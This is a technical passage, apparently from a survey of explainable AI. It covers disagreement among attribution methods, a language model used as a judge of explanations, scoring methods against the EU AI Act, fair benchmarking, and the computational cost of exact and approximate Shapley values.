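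Explanation methods are often closely related, so their errors may not be independent. For the earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, plain gradients, gradient × input, SmoothGrad with little noise and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood all give $x$ no credit at $x = 2$, while integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give it full credit. A majority vote would lead to the false conclusion that $x$ had nothing to do with the rise from 0 to 1.

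Schuster and Boge recognise that all methods may agree and still be wrong. They therefore first require each method to give consistent explanations in related cases. This test would remove methods that are mostly noise, but the four methods here would pass it, because they also give zero at 1.9 and 2.1.

Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. If this training makes the model simpler, the agreement may be justified, since methods have less room to differ on a simple model. But the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right, because the model was trained to produce it.

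Nauta and colleagues classify agreement between explanation methods as a test of coherence, not correctness. This seems right unless someone has shown that the methods answer the same question and tend to make different errors. When methods that answer the same question disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement is more informative than their agreement.

### Language models as judges

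*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can judge explanations in place of people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rated explanations from five methods on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness. No method was rated best on every quality. SHAP did best on faithfulness, and the counterfactual method DiCE did best on clarity and usefulness for taking action. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values, did best on simplicity.

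To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telephone customer would leave. Across four text explanations and eight qualities, the 32 average ratings from people had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those from GPT-5.4.

This figure mixes two kinds of agreement. If people and GPT-5.4 both rate every explanation as clear but not very useful, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best. To choose between methods, we need the correlation within each quality, which ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for usefulness in taking action. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations. With so few and no ties, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance one time in six, so the 0.80 for faithfulness is weak evidence of agreement.

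GPT-5.4 also never runs the model being explained, so it cannot check whether an explanation is faithful. Its faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME had a correlation of −0.13 with the result of a deletion test, but between 0.66 and 0.75 with three measures of stability. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues say the correlations with stability may partly reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

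GPT-5.4's ratings may also reflect the methods' reputations, because the prompt names the explanation method and the type of model. Researchers could test this by swapping the names SHAP and LIME in the prompts and checking whether the ratings follow the names or the explanations. Many of the practitioners also chose between explanations largely by reputation.

The researchers present the system as a first filter for large comparisons, not as a replacement for studies with people. It could help find explanations that are hard to read. A deletion test is better evidence of faithfulness because it uses the model.

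### Scores for the EU AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compare ten methods by how well they suit the European Union AI Act's explanation duties. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and including only features that influence the output. They had ChatGPT draft the scores, then reviewed the literature and changed every one. Their formula for combining the scores gives more weight to properties the law requires than to those it only favours.

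Article 86 of the act concerns explanations for people affected by a decision. The paper's marks and formula give these scores for it:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (minimal changes to the input) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
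| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The decimals make these scores look more precise than they are. The paper lists RuleSHAP in third place, but CEM and DiCE have the same total. If the experts had given CEM a 2 for stability instead of a 1, it would have scored 0.71 and come second. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights slightly did not alter the rankings, but they did not vary the experts' marks.

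SHAP ranks first because it scores 5, the maximum, on both faithfulness criteria, one of which requires that only features that influence the output get credit. When $f = x_1$, the version of SHAP that breaks the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ meets this criterion, but the version that preserves the correlation gives half the credit to $x_2$, which $f$ does not use. If both faithfulness scores fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's total would be 0.67 and Anchors would rank first.

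Sovrano and colleagues say their scores do not prove legal compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. The mapping is still useful as a checklist. For example, it shows that a method which describes only a model's average behaviour cannot explain an individual decision under Article 86, however faithful the method is.

### What to decide before comparing

A researcher who chooses the baselines, metrics and data sets after seeing the results can make almost any method win. Three baselines, 11 faithfulness metrics and nine data sets give 297 possible comparisons between two methods. If the methods are equally good, each will win about half of these, and the researcher can publish only the favourable ones.

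A fair comparison starts with the question the explanations should answer, because that determines which methods to include. Suppose a shop wants to know which purchases put its customers in cluster B rather than cluster A. The quantity to explain is the margin between a customer's squared distances to the two cluster centres, so the comparison should include only methods that divide this margin among the features. Plain gradients measure how fast the margin would change with each feature, so they should not be penalised for failing to add up to it.

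All methods should use the same baseline, which here is the point halfway between the two centres. Any deletion test should also reset features to that point, so that the test isn't biased towards any method.

The shop should also keep the data and the model the same throughout the comparison. It could draw 200 customers at random before looking at any explanations, and leave the clusters unchanged. To check whether the result holds more widely, it can repeat the whole comparison on another year's customers.

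The metric also has to match the question, and a deletion test on the margin would do that. The shop should include a random explanation as a baseline and report any further metrics separately instead of averaging them.

A fair comparison also needs to set how much computation each method gets. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues used 3,000 samples for LIME but needed only 128 for exact Shapley values, because seven features have 128 subsets. A comparison can let each method run until its results settle, which shows how good it can be, or give every method the same number of model runs, which shows which one to use when computation is limited. These two approaches may rank the methods differently.

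## Why are explanations expensive to compute, and what makes them cheaper?

With seven features, exact Shapley values need only 128 model outputs, but the number doubles with every further feature. The table compares them with cheaper methods, for a model that takes 10 milliseconds per run and 20 milliseconds for a backward pass:

| Explanation | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1, plus 1 backward pass | 0.03 seconds |
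| Integrated gradients at 50 points | 50, plus 50 backward passes | 1.5 seconds |
| LIME with 1,000 altered inputs | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 features | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours |
| Exact Shapley values, 30 features | 1,073,741,824 | 124 days |

The number of feature subsets used to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature, and Sarpong and Commey consider the exact computation generally infeasible above 20 features. Gradients avoid this doubling because one backward pass returns the slopes for all features.

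The table's figures are for a fixed baseline. If SHAP fills in absent features from background data, the model has to run several times for each subset. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) averages over 50 background cases for its tabular data, which would turn 2.9 hours into about six days. A graphics card can process many of these runs at once, but even a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more features in the same time.

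### Which models allow exact values?

A better algorithm can avoid the doubling for some models but probably not for others. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) first proves that, if the features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. The easy half of the proof is that the values sum to the output minus the average, so anyone who has them can work out the average.

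For linear regression, the average output equals the output at the average input. This shortcut fails for logistic regression. One example is the model $\sigma(10x_1 + 10x_2 - 15)$, where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average output is 0.25, but its output at the average input is 0.007.

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that exact values are feasible to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, such as random forests. For logistic regression and networks with sigmoid neurons, computing them is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

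A user can sometimes avoid heavy computation by explaining a different quantity, such as a logistic regression's log-odds instead of its probability. The log-odds are linear in the features, so their exact Shapley values take one multiplication per feature.

The problem gets harder if the features are correlated. If SHAP takes the joint distribution of the features directly from the training data, computing exact values is #P-hard even for a model that just returns one of its features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that even with a fixed baseline, exact values remain hard to compute for sigmoid networks, some recurrent networks and tree ensembles that output a class.

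These results concern exact values in the worst case, so they don't rule out good approximations. But Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that even guaranteeing an estimate within a given percentage of the true value is computationally hard. This requires distinguishing a tiny contribution from exactly zero.

### Using the structure of trees

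*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for trees without trying every subset of features. Suppose a tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else, and each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the training data. For a patient with both symptoms, TreeSHAP follows the patient's branch where a feature is known. Where a feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by their share of the training cases. The expected risk is 20 if neither symptom is known, 40 if one is and 80 if both are. Each symptom adds 20 if it becomes known first and 40 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30.

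Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's contribution. TreeSHAP goes down the tree once and keeps track of what share of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves, a depth of $D$ and $M$ features, this reduces the work from the order of $TL2^M$ to

$$TLD^2$$

With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the number of steps falls from about $10^{36}$ to $10^8$. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of such a model takes 0.08 seconds. At that speed, explaining 15,000 predictions takes 20 minutes, so users can explain a whole data set. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) combines such local explanations to explain the whole model.

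The drawback of this speed is that the explanation can depend on how the tree is built. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree in 98% of the training cases, and the model returns $x_1$. One tree can split only on $x_1$, while another can split on $x_2$ first and then on $x_1$ in both branches. The two trees give the same output for every input, but at $(1,1)$ TreeSHAP assigns 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ for the first tree, and 0.26 and 0.24 for the second. A version of TreeSHAP that uses background data gives both trees the same explanation, but it can take much longer.

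In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) made the common version faster without changing what it calculates. Their method includes each of the other features with probability $p$, then averages the result over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. In the example, fever adds 20 if the cough is unknown and 40 if it is known, so its expected contribution is $20(1-p) + 40p$. The average over $p$ is 30, as before. Deeper trees give a longer polynomial, but they found that eight well-chosen values of $p$ are enough to reach the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

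On 12 benchmark models, this method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, has adopted it. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a further average speed-up of 5.46 times on graphics cards. The largest gain, 62 times, was on a tree with 16,384 leaves, but the older method did better in some comparisons on forests of trees. The time saved therefore depends on the shape of the model.

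Some users also train a tree model as a surrogate for a neural network so that they can apply TreeSHAP to it.

### Choosing better samples

For models without a convenient structure, Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. Its linear fit returns the exact values if it covers all subsets and gives each subset $S$ of the $d$ features the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

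The coefficients must also sum to the output minus its baseline value. Kernel SHAP saves model runs by sampling subsets with probabilities proportional to these weights, instead of using every subset.

Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, keeps the regression but changes the sampling. A subset's leverage score measures how poorly other subsets can replace it in the regression. Musco and Witter proved that this score is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$, so the method can draw a size uniformly at random and then a random subset of that size. With 100 features, Kernel SHAP takes about 20% of its samples from subsets that contain one feature or all but one, while Leverage SHAP takes only 2%.

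With this change, the number of runs needed to reach a given regression accuracy grows roughly like $d \log d$. Going from 20 to 40 features multiplies the number of subsets by about a million but $d \log d$ by only 2.5. The guarantee for the Shapley values themselves is weaker when a linear model fits the outputs poorly.

The table shows the average squared error, divided by the squared length of the true attributions, with ten runs per feature. The optimised version of Kernel SHAP avoids drawing the same subset twice and pairs each subset with its complement, which contains all the other features.

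| Data | Kernel SHAP | Optimised Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of optimised Kernel SHAP on average across eight data sets. But the reduction was 92% for California, which has few features, and only 29% for NHANES, which has many. For the larger data sets, the older optimisations had already removed most of the error.

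Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing helps so much. Half the difference between a subset's output and its complement's output is called the odd part, and the Shapley values depend on nothing else. For $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero:

| Features at their real value | Output | Odd part |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1.5 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | −1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 3 | 1.5 |

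In the original outputs, $x_1$ adds 2 or 3 depending on the order. In the odd part, $x_1$ adds 2.5 and $x_2$ adds 0.5 in either order, so the order no longer causes noise. Pairing makes Kernel SHAP exact whenever features interact only in pairs.

Their own method, OddSHAP, also models larger interactions. It fits a tree model to the sampled outputs to find the interactions that matter, then runs a regression on those with an odd number of features. With 10,000 samples, its error was at least six times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on all seven plotted tasks. With about 100 runs per feature, however, its error on two neural networks was only 1.7 and 2.7 times smaller, and another estimator did slightly better on both. Ten times as many samples can also make OddSHAP's own calculations take a thousand times as long, not counting the model runs.

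An assumption that suits tree models can fail badly on neural networks. One alternative to OddSHAP assumes that five or more features never interact. Its error was about seven times smaller than OddSHAP's for a tree model of cancer data, but about 40 times larger for a neural network for images.

A method can also use the outputs it has already computed to choose which subset to try next. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a statistical model that estimates which subset would reveal the most about the Shapley values. This needs fewer runs of the model being explained, but choosing the subsets can take longer than running that model. A single explanation with 2,048 runs took up to 23 hours.

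*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634, with about the same accuracy on average. It fits only the odd part, updates the statistical model less often and reuses earlier calculations. OddSHAP still reaches a given accuracy sooner if a model run takes 0.01 seconds, but from 0.1 seconds per run, ShapleyOG has the lower average error for the same total time. ShapleyOG therefore suits large models, or cases where every subset requires training a new model.

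### Training a network to explain

A company that has to explain millions of predictions can train a second network to produce the attributions. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced a way to do this without computing any true Shapley values first. During training, it draws an input $x$ and a random subset $S$, runs the original model and adjusts the second network to reduce

$$\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)\Big)^2$$

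Here $v_x(S)$ is the model's output for $x$ with only the features in $S$ present, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the attribution the second network predicts. This is the same regression as Kernel SHAP's, but fitted over many inputs instead of one. After training, each explanation takes one run of the second network. *FastSHAP* reports accurate estimates on tabular and image data, and a speed-up of several orders of magnitude over methods that compute each explanation from scratch.

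Whether the network needs fewer model runs than sampling depends on how many explanations it produces. If training takes 10 million model runs and sampling takes 2,000 per explanation, the network saves runs only after 5,000 explanations. When the company changes its model, it has to retrain the network, or the network will keep explaining the old model.

*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains the network on noisy estimates of the explanations that take little computation. This can work because random errors partly cancel out across similar inputs, but the network still learns any systematic error.

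A learned explainer gives the same answer every time, so it can look more reliable than sampling even when it is less accurate. Suppose that for $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ it always returns 2 and 1. The two values correctly sum to 3, but each is wrong by 0.5. An estimate from 100 random orders varies from run to run, but its standard error is 0.05. Repeating the explanation would therefore reveal the sampling error but not the network's larger error. To detect such errors, the company should recalculate some explanations with a slow method, including some for unusual inputs, which were the least common in the network's training data.

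### Long texts and few interactions

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three. Usually the words interact strongly in only a few of these groups, as "not" and "good" do in a film review. SPEX, a method for language models, uses this sparsity to find interactions among about 1,000 features.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) adds the observation that large interactions usually come with smaller ones. If three words matter as a group, some of the pairs or single words in it usually matter too. ProxySPEX hides random parts of the text, records the language model's outputs and fits boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict them. It then extracts the important interactions from the trees. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX. It also reproduced the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that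 give each feature a single number.

These savings depend on the assumption about smaller interactions. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Hiding one word then doesn't change the average output when the other is hidden at random. Boosted trees choose each split by its immediate benefit, and splitting on either word alone has none, so they may miss the interaction.

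### The extra cost of unsupervised models

A classifier's user usually explains one class, but a representation may have 768 axes. Explaining each axis takes 768 attributions, while the wrapper of Crabbé and van der Schaar, which turns the representation into one number, takes one. How much time this saves depends on the attribution method. With the same model speeds as before:

| Method | Wrapper | All 768 axes |
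|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.03 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Integrated gradients at 50 points | 1.5 seconds | 13 minutes |
| LIME with 1,000 altered inputs | 10 seconds | 10 seconds, plus 768 linear fits |

Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each axis. LIME and Kernel SHAP need no extra model runs for additional axes, because each run returns the values on all of them. For these two methods, the wrapper mainly spares the user from reading 768 explanations.

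The size of a similarity explanation grows with the square of the number of features. BiLRP's full table for two images of 128 by 128 pixels would take up roughly a gigabyte, but the number of backward passes depends only on the number of axes. With 100 axes, a program can store the attributions for each axis, about 3.3 million numbers in all, and calculate a table entry only when someone needs it.

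Explaining a clustering can take very little computation or a great deal. For k-means with two centres, each feature's contribution to the difference between the squared distances to the centres is its exact Shapley value if the baseline is the midpoint between them. A shop with 1,000 features per customer can therefore explain a customer's cluster with 1,000 small calculations instead of $2^{1000}$ model runs.

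If a clustering algorithm cannot place a new point without starting again, every altered input requires a new clustering. At one minute per clustering, 1,000 altered inputs take almost 17 hours. A classifier trained on the finished clusters avoids these reruns but adds its own errors. If the classifier is a tree model, TreeSHAP can explain it in a fraction of a second.

### What researchers should report

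A claim that one method is ten times faster than another is hard to interpret without each method's error. Researchers should report the number of model runs, the total time and the error at the same budget. The number of runs alone would make ShaplEIG look efficient, although it could take most of a day to choose them. Total time isn't enough alone either, because it depends on the hardware and the model's speed. The ShapleyOG results address both problems by adding the method's overhead to the model's running time at several assumed model speeds.

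The total computation should include everything the method needs, such as training an explainer or averaging over background data. For a learned explainer, the computation per explanation also depends on how many explanations the training is spread over.

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact values, so many benchmarks use tree models or inputs with few features. Good results there may not carry over to a large network. A user can test an estimator on the actual model by dividing the input into 12 groups of features, computing the exact values for the groups, and comparing the estimates with them. The exact values take 4,096 runs of the model, or 41 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. The test does not measure the error for single features, which may interact within a group in ways it does not detect.
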